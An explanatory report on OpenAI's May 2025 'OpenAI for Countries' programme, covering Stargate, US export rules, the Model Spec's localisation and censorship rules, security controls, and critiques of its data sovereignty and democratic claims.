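# OpenAI for Countries: the May 2025 launch and its offer to governments

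## What OpenAI announced on 7 May 2025, and why then

OpenAI for Countries is a programme of partnerships between national governments and OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) announced it on 7 May 2025 in a short post, *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (the launch text). The company offered to help governments build data centers on their territory, to provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, to keep strengthening the security of its models, and to raise a national start-up fund with them. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. It named no candidates or prices, and invited interested governments to approach it through their representatives in the United States or through its offices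 abroad.

### Data centers, chips and megawatts

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialised chips, with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let them work as one machine. Ordinary computers are far too slow to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated that it would take an iPhone 12 more than 60,000 years.

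To train a model, chips process an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Inference is running the finished model, which happens whenever someone asks ChatGPT a question. Training a leading model occupies a great many closely connected chips for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of millions of separate jobs that a company can spread over many sites. A country that hosts chips for inference can therefore serve ChatGPT to its citizens from its own soil without being able to train a comparable model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expected the deals to vary. He said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* that some places might want "an inference model for a specific purpose".

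The United States also had a reason to put inference abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated the growth in AI's worldwide power demand at 60 to 330 percent of the growth in US electricity generation, and other industries were competing for that same supply. If that held, most new AI data centers would have to be built outside the United States, and the US government might want to reserve new domestic power for training.

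The industry usually gives the size of a data center in megawatts. Chips differ in speed and owners replace them every few years, but the power connection stays and limits how many chips can run at once. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of a hearing on 8 May 2025, Michael Intrator, head of the cloud company CoreWeave, cites more than 250,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) running on 360 megawatts. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, so a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would power about 700,000 of them. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to what the computing equipment draws, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The sites in its survey range from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city such as Albany, New York, to over 1,000, enough for San Diego. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*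 page reported that the record size for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the second day of Donald Trump's new term, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stood beside the president at the White House with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Nolan (2025), in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, reported that Trump had announced a $500 billion project. Stargate is a private venture, though many people understandably took it for a federal programme. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, with no US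 government body among them. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) noted that MGX is an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, so Stargate had a Gulf backer months before OpenAI asked other countries to invest.

Construction began in Abilene, Texas. Altman visited the site on the day of the launch and told senators the next morning that it would be the largest AI training facility in the world. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the finished campus will cost $32 billion, use as much electricity as the population of Seattle, and occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. Few governments have ever bought anything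 like it, and a country that asked for its own Stargate could have had in mind a project one-twentieth the size.

The name Stargate has come to cover more over time. In January 2025, OpenAI described Stargate as a company that would build in the United States. In May, it called its offer to governments "a new initiative within the Stargate project". In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described Stargate as a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

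### Where the offer came from

The political argument predates Stargate. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article titled "Who will control the future of AI?", Altman described two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits widely and one in which authoritarian states use AI to entrench themselves. "There is no third option", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). He proposed a coalition led by the United States. According to Axios (2024), he wanted better security against the theft of models, many more data centers and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy" for AI, and an international body to set norms. As part of that diplomacy, he asked Washington for clear export rules that covered which chips, training data and code could sit in the data centers that other countries were racing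 to build. Less than ten months later, OpenAI was offering to help build such data centers.

OpenAI had said it wanted foreign investment in American AI before it offered countries partnerships and asked them for money. Its Economic Blueprint, published in January 2025, estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and warned that the money would flow to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it.

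OpenAI's own account of the programme begins a month later, in Paris, where governments and companies met for the AI Action Summit. Lehane told Axios that countries there kept telling the company they wanted a version of Stargate, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* carried the same account. In the launch text, OpenAI wrote that many countries had asked for help and that "they want their own Stargates and similar projects", but it did not name them. The requests may well have been genuine, but OpenAI was also soliciting them in Paris. Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’*, reported a briefing on 11 February at which OpenAI staff said they wanted to make democratic AI available to governments around the world. Lehane told the room that only the United States and China could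 build AI at scale, and that one of them would lay the "global rails". OpenAI had not yet decided how other countries would get access, though a spokesperson thought it would probably start with close partners such as NATO members.

On 13 March, Lehane (2025) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a fuller plan, OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Much of it concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. According to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, the rule would have introduced a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on model weights. It sorted countries into three tiers and limited chips for the middle one.

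Lehane proposed to keep the tiers and redraw them:

- Tier I would take in American allies and other countries that committed themselves to democratic AI principles and posed little risk of passing chips on. They would face no national caps on computing power. Their data centers might have to exclude Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips, and stay under the corporate control of firms with headquarters in Tier I countries.
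- Tier II would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements and have a published route upward.
- Tier III, meaning China and a small group aligned with it, would get nothing.

He also proposed a "Compact for AI" among allies and partners, who would ease each other's access to capital and supply chains and accept common standards for protecting data centers. Over time it could grow into a worldwide network to compete with China's infrastructure alliances. OpenAI for Countries resembles a company-run version of this compact, in which OpenAI signs the agreements and the US government has a less prominent role. The March document also uses some sales terms. Lehane called the whole world minus China and its few allies the "Total Addressable Market", and the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails"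 the serviceable part of it. The launch text repeats the rails metaphor.

### The definition of democratic AI

At the launch, OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI whose development, use and deployment "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: people's freedom to choose how they work with AI and direct it, preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", and a free market with free competition.

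The same three ideas appear in the January blueprint and again in Lehane's submission, but with conditions that the May version leaves out. In the earlier versions, users and developers had their freedom in exchange for following clear safety standards, and were accountable when they failed to. Governments were to refrain from using AI against their own citizens and also from using it "to threaten or coerce other states". The May version omits both the conditions on users and developers and the limit on coercing other states. It also no longer describes the principles as ones America has always stood for, an understandable cut in a text for foreign governments. In March Lehane had wanted countries to commit to principles "set out by the US government", but in May OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a partner was democratic enough. None of its examples requires a partner to hold elections.

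Altman was also using the phrase in a second sense. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published on 5 May in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, he recalled that many people around the company had once thought only a trusted few should handle advanced AI. He contrasted this with a "path of democratic AI" that puts the tools in everyone's hands. Democratic here means widely available, and has little to do with how a state governs itself. Later in the letter, he returned to the geopolitical sense, writing that he wanted democratic AI to prevail over authoritarian AI. The offer to governments draws on both senses, and providing ChatGPT to every citizen makes AI widely available under any kind of government.

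### The week of the launch

The letter to employees accompanied a new plan for the company's ownership. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and since 2019 had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns. Under the plan of 5 May, the nonprofit would keep control, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh its mission alongside its shareholders' interests), and ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. One reason Altman gave was that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries two days later, it urgently needed capital, was still negotiating with Microsoft, its largest partner, and did not yet have regulators' approval for the change. OpenAI completed the change that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit holds 26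 percent of the new corporation and Microsoft roughly 27 percent.

On 8 May Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. At his previous appearance in Congress, in 2023, he had proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. This time he warned a largely friendly panel about rules that would slow the country down, as Goldman (2025) observed in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. The hearing was about beating China, and the new programme fitted that theme well. Altman (2025)
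described the bargain more plainly in *Testimony of Sam Altman* than the launch text had. OpenAI would help countries build data centers and start-up ecosystems, and "in exchange" they would invest in Stargate and thereby in continued American leadership. Under questioning he went further, telling Senator Andy Kim that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to services like ChatGPT (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

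The export rules changed in the same few days. On 7 May, the day of the launch, Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) cited a source saying that the administration would drop the diffusion rule the next day. A Commerce Department spokesperson promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. Senator Ted Cruz opened the hearing on the 8th by welcoming Trump's confirmation that he planned to rescind the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told the bureau's officials not to enforce the rule and said that a replacement would follow "in the future".

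OpenAI made its offer "in coordination with the US government", and it could hardly have done otherwise. American companies (Nvidia, Google and Amazon) design the chips that fill the world's major AI data centers, and the US government can block their export. As Axios noted on launch day, OpenAI would therefore have to work out with the government where it could deploy its technology. Under the diffusion rule, Poland, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would all have faced limits on their data centers. The rule's removal lifted that obstacle, but the administration had yet to decide what form the new controls would take. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which Trump was due to visit the following week, were already lobbying for easier terms.

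Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued against the caps before the senators, saying the caps had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on American suppliers. He asked how a country could bet its critical infrastructure on a supplier that might be unable to deliver. The same concern applies to approvals that Washington can give or withhold case by case, and OpenAI could not resolve it on its own in May 2025.

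## The terms of the offer, one by one

The offer takes up five bullet points in the launch text, fewer than 250 words in all. Four list what OpenAI "will" do, and the fifth says that partner countries "would" invest in Stargate. OpenAI called the arrangements "formalized infrastructure collaborations", which could mean anything from a binding contract to a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent that usually has no legal force.

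OpenAI's goal for the first phase was "to pursue 10 projects with individual countries or regions". It gave no date, named no partner and did not define a region. The Decoder reported that the initiative "will begin with ten international projects", which is firmer than OpenAI's wording. A company can pursue a project without finishing it, and OpenAI did not say whether a signed letter would be enough to count towards the ten or whether a project would need a working data center.

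BusinessGhana's *OpenAI wants to team up with governments to grow AI infrastructure* and The Decoder both reported OpenAI's statement that it and the governments would fund the programme, but neither gave the split. Lehane had told Axios that there would be no standard deal, so OpenAI may have had no general price to quote. Later that month Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Fortune (2025) that it was "not just about having capital", so countries with little to spend were apparently welcome too. He said OpenAI would provide "the engine" and the countries "the steering".

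### Data centers in the partner country

OpenAI promised to "help build in-country data center capacity". It expected the data centers to support the sovereignty of a country's data (the state's legal and practical control over it), create local industries, and make it easy to adapt AI and use national data "in a private and compliant way". It did not specify whose law the data centers would comply with, though presumably it meant the host country's.

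OpenAI offered to "help build" data centers without specifying who would find the land, secure the power, pay for the chips, or own and run the buildings. Axios reported that OpenAI aimed to build and operate the centers with its partners, who would help to fund them. OpenAI also did not specify a size, so the wording covers both a 50-megawatt site and a 1,000-megawatt one.

Much of the financial risk depends on who commits to using the capacity. Lenders want an off-taker, a customer that promises to rent the machines for years. If OpenAI takes that role, the site's owners will receive rent as long as OpenAI can pay it. If the government does, taxpayers owe the money even if citizens hardly use the service. OpenAI did not say in May 2025 which arrangement it intended.

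### ChatGPT for citizens

The second promise was to "provide customized ChatGPT to citizens" to improve healthcare, education and public services. OpenAI described this as "AI of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". The wording echoes Lincoln's Gettysburg Address but replaces the people with a country's needs, which the government that signs the deal would presumably decide.

OpenAI did not say whether citizens would get the service free, which version they would get, or whether "citizens" meant everyone or a group such as students. Free access for a whole population would cost money every year, and OpenAI did not say who would pay. OpenAI also promised to respect "future global standards", which did not yet exist.

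On launch day, Axios called the extent of customization one of the big questions. OpenAI answered it in stages. On 12 September 2025 it added a line to the launch text that pointed readers to "the principles that guide our OpenAI for Countries work". These are very probably the "red-line principles" in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that it published a new version of the Model Spec that same day, with a fuller overview of its goals for safe behavior and use. The overview in the next version, dated 27 October, contains the red-line principles, and OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a post of 6 February on localization, applies them to OpenAI for Countries by name.

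In the October version, OpenAI (2025) made three commitments for every deployment of its models, which would include a government's:

- The models should never facilitate severe harms, such as acts of violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance.
- OpenAI will not allow anyone to use them for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes.
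- OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI.

OpenAI made further commitments for ChatGPT and other products it offers directly to consumers. People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behavior. Localization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

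That last commitment depends on a ranking of instructions to a model. The five levels of authority, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set or change system rules. Developers are the businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Context alone can override a guideline.

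In the February post, OpenAI said a local version can speak the language with a local accent, respect local law, reflect cultural norms and values, and follow the national curriculum. Localization may affect tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI did not mention the exception for legal compliance when it stated this limit, but it then explained how ChatGPT would handle content that the law requires it to omit, so the exception evidently still applies. The release notes for the Model Spec versions of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the red lines.

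### A request to remove forbidden content

Suppose that a partner country's law forbids accounts of a massacre by its army, and a minister asks OpenAI to remove them from the national ChatGPT. In a close parallel, OpenAI's Model Spec used the question "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" to illustrate good and bad answers. A good answer covers the protests and massacre of 1989 and mentions that China heavily censors the subject. A refusal breaks the Spec's rules, and so does a pleasant account of the square's monuments. But the example doesn't include a local law that binds ChatGPT itself.

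OpenAI would have to check the minister's request against the red lines. If the removal amounted to manipulation, or eroded participation in civic processes, OpenAI would have to refuse, whatever the law required. The minister would reply that he is enforcing a statute and that leaving out one chapter of history manipulates nobody. An opposition party could answer that voters cannot judge the army if they cannot read its record. The Model Spec contains no test to settle the argument, and OpenAI would decide.

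If OpenAI decided that the request crossed no red line, its rule on applicable laws would apply. That rule, which has system authority, says the assistant should work within local law in local deployments, "consistent with our Red-line principles". The principle that the assistant should take an objective point of view has only user authority, two levels lower. The principle that no topic is off limits, which the Tiananmen example illustrates, is only a guideline. On rank alone, then, the rule on applicable laws prevails. But it also says that when the law requires changes to a response, the assistant must avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions. It is hard to form an informed opinion of the army without knowing about the massacre, so the minister and his critics could both cite the rule.

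The February post makes the minister's case harder, because deleting a massacre changes the substance of a history lesson. A month later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment never to use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity" in products like ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation, often unseen by the user, and they would be an obvious way to give one country's ChatGPT its own rules. OpenAI may consider an omission compatible with objectivity as long as the user knows about it. That would reconcile the documents, but OpenAI does not say so in them.

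The user would at least get a notice. Whenever ChatGPT leaves something out of a response because of local law, beyond what the Model Spec already restricts, it must state what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds. A student who asked about the army might read that the law required ChatGPT to leave out material on a military operation. This protects the student, who then knows to look elsewhere, as the reader of a censored textbook may not. The notice's value depends on its wording, though. The student would learn almost nothing from "historical material" but nearly everything from "killings of civilians by the army", and the minister would surely press for the vaguer phrase.

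A stricter law might also forbid the notice. OpenAI's red lines take precedence over its rule on local law, and they include openness about changes that local laws require, so OpenAI ought to refuse to comply with such a ban. Neither the Model Spec nor the February post explains whether OpenAI would then withdraw the service, or how a user could appeal to anyone outside the company. It is also unclear what counts as a legal requirement. A statute or court order presumably does, but a minister's letter might not.

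A government could avoid some of these limits by offering something other than the consumer ChatGPT. OpenAI makes extra commitments for its consumer products, but it only encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them. A ministry that built its own assistant on OpenAI's models would count as a developer. Under the Model Spec, a developer may, for instance, tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may never learn of the instruction. The ministry could do this without a censorship law, though OpenAI's usage policies and its red lines for all deployments would still apply. OpenAI says users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, but that helps only where those products are available.

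The rules also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. ChatGPT might therefore leave something out without showing the citizen a notice.

### Security and safety controls

In the third item of the launch text, OpenAI said it would continue investing in the controls on its models as they became more powerful, including the physical security of data centers. It called respect for democratic processes and human rights critical to AI safety and said it was "excited to collaborate" on ways for people around the world to shape AI, wording that commits it to very little. Some public consultation followed. In its release notes, OpenAI credits a process called Collective Alignment with several improvements to the September 2025 Model Spec, but does not connect the process with partner governments.

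On 17 May 2025 OpenAI linked to a short security paper from the launch text. The paper addresses a problem created by the first two promises. To answer citizens' questions from within their country, a data center must hold the model's weights. OpenAI would therefore be sending its most valuable property abroad, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

The paper sets out three guiding principles. OpenAI wanted to extend its lead in the technology, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. None is about the partner country's security. The third also seems to limit the offer, since no partner could expect a site more advanced than the American ones.

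The paper then describes how OpenAI would protect its models with hardware security features, cryptography and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even from inside the network. OpenAI would also guard against dishonest insiders and tampering in the supply chain. No person or organization would get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval". Read literally, that includes the host government's own staff and auditors, so a state that owned the building would still need OpenAI's permission to examine the model running there.

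OpenAI would also evaluate the risk before each deployment of a new model. It warned that some advanced models might pose dangers under its Preparedness Framework that were "incompatible with certain deployment environments". The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. As OpenAI explains in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before development can continue.

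OpenAI had therefore already committed itself to checking its models for danger. Under the security paper, it would also consider where a model would run. It could approve a model for a site in Texas but not for one in a partner's capital, and the partner would then have to use an older model. The paper gives no criteria for a suitable site, and OpenAI promised no advance warning, explanation or compensation if it held a model back. The controls mainly protect OpenAI and, through it, American export policy. They also benefit the partner, because a break-in at the site could expose its citizens' data, but the partner has no say in how they work.

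Regulation now covers some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company manages catastrophic risks under a California law, and how it assesses systemic risks and protects its models under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A partner in the EU would now get part of the third item even without signing an agreement with OpenAI.

### The national start-up fund

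OpenAI and the partner country would together "raise and deploy a national start-up fund", using "local as well as OpenAI capital". This is the only place in the launch text where OpenAI mentions putting in its own capital. The reasoning is that computing capacity does more for an economy if local people build companies on it. OpenAI hoped for new jobs, companies and revenue, and also wanted the infrastructure to serve existing public and private needs.

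OpenAI did not give the fund's size or the ratio between its contribution and the "local" capital, which could come from a ministry, a state pension fund, a bank or private investors. It also did not say who would choose the companies or own the shares, or whether it could contribute credits for its services instead of cash. Axios reported that countries would be able to join the fund, so joining may have been optional.

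A government would also want to know whether the start-ups could use a competitor's models. If they had to use OpenAI's, some of the fund's public money would return to OpenAI as fees, making the fund partly a sales subsidy. Even without that requirement, OpenAI would invest in these companies, probably supply many of them and sometimes compete with them. Technology investors often hold several of these roles at once, and contracts can address the conflicts of interest, but the launch text includes no such safeguards.

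### Investment in Stargate

The last item is what partner countries would do in return. OpenAI wrote that they would put money into the growth of "the global Stargate Project", which it presented as a way to keep America ahead in AI. In the security paper, OpenAI instead wrote that the programme includes "commitments from partner nations" to invest in expanding Stargate "here in the U.S."

The difference could be worth billions of dollars to a partner. A government that paid for a data center at home could argue that it had expanded the global Stargate Project and so met its obligation. Under the security paper's wording, it would still owe a contribution to sites in America. Altman's phrase "in exchange" before the Senate fits that wording better, since a country that pays only for its own data center has given little in exchange.

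OpenAI did not say how much a country should invest in Stargate or give a formula, such as a dollar for Stargate for every dollar spent at home. It also did not say whether the money would buy shares, be a loan or pay for computing in advance. Shares might bring profits and perhaps a vote, a loan would bring interest, and an advance payment would bring only the computing. The Emirati fund MGX, already an equity funder of Stargate, was a possible model, but the offer did not mention it.

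The offer also doesn't specify the order of events. A country might invest in Stargate first and then find that the US government would not license the chips for its local site, or that OpenAI considered the site unsuitable for its newest model. Neither the launch text nor the security paper would entitle the country to a refund, so it would have to negotiate that right in its own contract.

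## The case for the offer and the case against it

Reporters noticed several of these gaps within weeks. On launch day, Axios wrote that people in the United States and abroad disagreed about what democratic AI meant, and that worldwide expansion would be one key to making OpenAI's massive investments pay off. AFP's *OpenAI offers to help countries build AI systems* (2025) linked the offer to competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose powerful, cheap models had alarmed Silicon Valley.

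The Decoder compared the offer with OpenAI's separate published plan for Europe, which urged the EU to increase its computing capacity by 300 percent by 2030, create a €1 billion fund for pilot projects and train 100 million people in basic AI skills. OpenAI committed itself to very little in that plan, and The Decoder concluded that the company expected Europe to invest but not to make the decisions.

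Partner countries were to pay into Stargate, which is private, but some coverage got this wrong. Crouse (2025), in the TechRepublic article *OpenAI for Countries Offers ‘A Clear Alternative to Authoritarian Versions of AI’*, wrote that OpenAI had "joined the US federal Stargate Project" and that the partnerships would use Stargate's funds. Readers could have concluded that Washington was subsidising data centers abroad.

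Three weeks later Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, asked whether countries could afford the programme. Jason Kwon answered that capital was not everything, but this was hard to test because his example was the United Arab Emirates, a wealthy country that had just become the first partner. A country with less money may have something else to trade. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of what American companies sell to governments, reports that Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality data in its own language in return for access.

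### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI argued that most countries cannot build a leading model, so their choice is whose model to use. Shortly before Stargate was announced, Chris Lehane made this argument in a Brunswick Review interview, *A Race for the World*. He said that only the United States and China could build AI at scale, a claim he later repeated in Paris, and he put the American lead at between six months and three years. He called the contest zero-sum. In May he told Axios there was "a window" to get much of the world building on democratic AI before it had to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

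The claim about scarcity has good support outside the company. South Korea is sponsoring a competition among five local technology companies to build a national model, which one official said would help to "secure Korea's technological sovereignty in the AI era". The Taipei Times (2025) called it nearly impossible to take on OpenAI or DeepSeek from scratch and expected the project to divert immense amounts of capital. Meinhardt and colleagues, who criticize much of what companies sell as sovereignty, agree that most countries cannot feasibly develop a frontier model at home.

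Lehane also made an economic argument to Europeans. He said many of them had come to see social media as extractive because it took their data and made the money elsewhere. AI, he argued, would be productive, provided that countries built and used it at home. He suggested that Britain could combine the National Health Service's records with local talent to create the world's leading healthcare model, then sell it abroad. OpenAI for Countries does not quite offer that. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has said it does not aim to give countries a path to owning their models. Britain could adapt OpenAI's model for its hospitals, but OpenAI would still own the model.

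Kwon used his image of the engine and the steering to present this division of labour as a strength. A government could concentrate on hospitals and schools and leave the most expensive part to someone else. Schwartz asked whether Trump's isolationism might put countries off American suppliers. Kwon replied that OpenAI's job was to listen to what countries wanted to achieve.

Governments that signed up gave their own reasons, which had little to do with a contest between democracy and autocracy. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* reports that the Emirati government described its project as a platform for "safe, secure and responsible AI" with "long-term benefits for humanity". Speaking beside Kwon in Malaysia, Kiril Evtimov, the chief technology officer of G42, the Emirati AI company in the deal, was more practical. He said that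 countries would have to be inventive about autonomy, for instance by using open-source models in government services when other routes cost too much, and that "technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get".

At home, OpenAI emphasised the benefit to the United States. OpenAI (2025) told the US Energy Department in a submission that partner countries would be "investing in America" and in AI led by American companies. This is compatible with the benefits it described to foreign governments, since a deal can benefit both sides, but a foreign minister who read the submission would probably have asked for better terms.

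### Schaake's objections

Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticized the offer in May 2025 on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. She called the launch "a pretty clever move" that placed OpenAI close to governments at a time when they welcomed help. She objected that companies already had too much power over public infrastructure, and that legislators and regulators cannot govern systems whose workings they are not allowed to examine. Asked what she would tell an official in Kenya, she said she would first want to know why the country needed the partnership.

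Schaake's fuller critique, *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, in the Financial Times, probably dates from June 2025. By then OpenAI had signed its first deal, with the Emirates. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, scored the country 18 out of 100. Schaake added that the US State Department had itself documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there. She could not see how OpenAI would build "democratic rails" in a country hostile to free expression.

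Her other two objections concerned the US government. US law can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so she thought OpenAI could not credibly promise data sovereignty. She also thought a president could use access to AI as leverage. She cited the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who had reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions, and Ukrainian officials who had lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar while Trump was pressing their country to negotiate. She suggested that the United States would have even more leverage if it could turn off a country's AI.

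Schaake overstated one point when she wrote that OpenAI would own every layer, from the data centers to the user interface. The launch text left open who would own the data centers. Her argument still holds, because whoever controls the model can withhold it from a data center that someone else owns.

Other critics reached similar conclusions. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, the investor Benaich (2025) wrote that the Emirates were spending $20 billion on a supposedly sovereign project that relied entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s plan for “democratic AI”* described OpenAI as selling its technology to countries and turning them into investors.

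China hawks in Washington had nearly the opposite complaint. They feared that OpenAI might harm US national security by helping to build AI infrastructure in the Middle East. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, answered that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States", which also supports Schaake's claim about who gains most.

### Who counts as democratic

In the Brunswick Review interview, before the launch, Lehane said he wanted export policies that let America share frontier models with allies while keeping them from countries that "don't share our values". He listed personal freedom and the rule of law among those values. Given those criteria, it is surprising that the Emirates became the first partner.

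After the deal, OpenAI argued instead that "partnering with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal", as Meinhardt and colleagues quote it. On this view, "democratic" describes what the technology brings to a country, and an autocracy could be an especially worthwhile partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* accordingly presented the Emirati site as part of the foundation for a "democratically powered AI network". Asked at the launch about governments that might use AI to amass control, Lehane had told Axios that OpenAI wanted to protect individual freedoms.

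The argument for engagement is plausible. People under a censored press might learn a good deal from a chatbot that answers frankly, and if OpenAI refused to serve them, their government could buy one it could control more easily. But the argument holds only if the chatbot's answers stay frank. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported plans for a ChatGPT fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would remain available there, though OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

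If the specialised version follows the monarchy's line, the liberalising argument fails for the people who use it, even if OpenAI's red lines stop the state from using the model for mass surveillance. Researchers could check fairly easily whether the version follows that line by asking both versions the same questions about political prisoners, the ruling family and labour conditions, in Arabic and English, and comparing what is missing from the answers. It would be far harder to establish whether ChatGPT makes the Emirates freer, because a change in the Freedom House score could have many other causes.

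The Emirati deal has largely settled who may be a partner. The UAE was accepted with a score of 18, so "democratic" cannot have meant that partners must be democracies. OpenAI could still show that the word excludes someone by publishing its criteria, or by naming a government it rejected even though Washington would have approved the deal. Until it does, American export policy is the only filter on partners that outsiders can observe.

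### US orders and data held abroad

The law that worried Schaake is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. Congress passed it in March 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether they store it inside or outside the US. OpenAI very probably counts as such a provider.

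The CLOUD Act does not let investigators search data at will. To read the content of messages, they normally need a warrant, for which they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena gets them more limited records, such as a subscriber's name. The provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order, but the Act itself allows this only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom does. Where there is no such agreement, the provider has to rely on an older doctrine, under which courts weigh the conflict between the two countries' laws. The Act also creates no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

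Schaake was right that hosting data locally does not shield it from the Act. But she called the arrangement a "critical backdoor", which suggests secret and unlimited access, whereas a company can contest a court order under the Act. Intelligence agencies work under separate statutes, which a worried government would also have to consider.

A nurse in a partner country might ask the national ChatGPT to summarise a patient's file. If OpenAI runs the data center and stores the conversation, a US warrant reaches it much as if it were stored in Texas. If the health ministry encrypts the stored file and alone holds the key, OpenAI can hand over only scrambled text. But the file has to be decrypted for the model to summarise it, so the text is exposed during processing. Confidential computing, which does the processing inside protected hardware, reduces this exposure, provided that OpenAI keeps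 no readable copy afterwards. If a local company owns and operates the site and OpenAI cannot access the conversations, OpenAI may have nothing to hand over.

Cloud companies already sell versions of all this. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service whose customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and can revoke access at any time. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology that is meant to keep the data under European law. Amazon's new European cloud has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, which according to the survey gives narrower legal protection. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues take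 these promises as an admission that the technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction.

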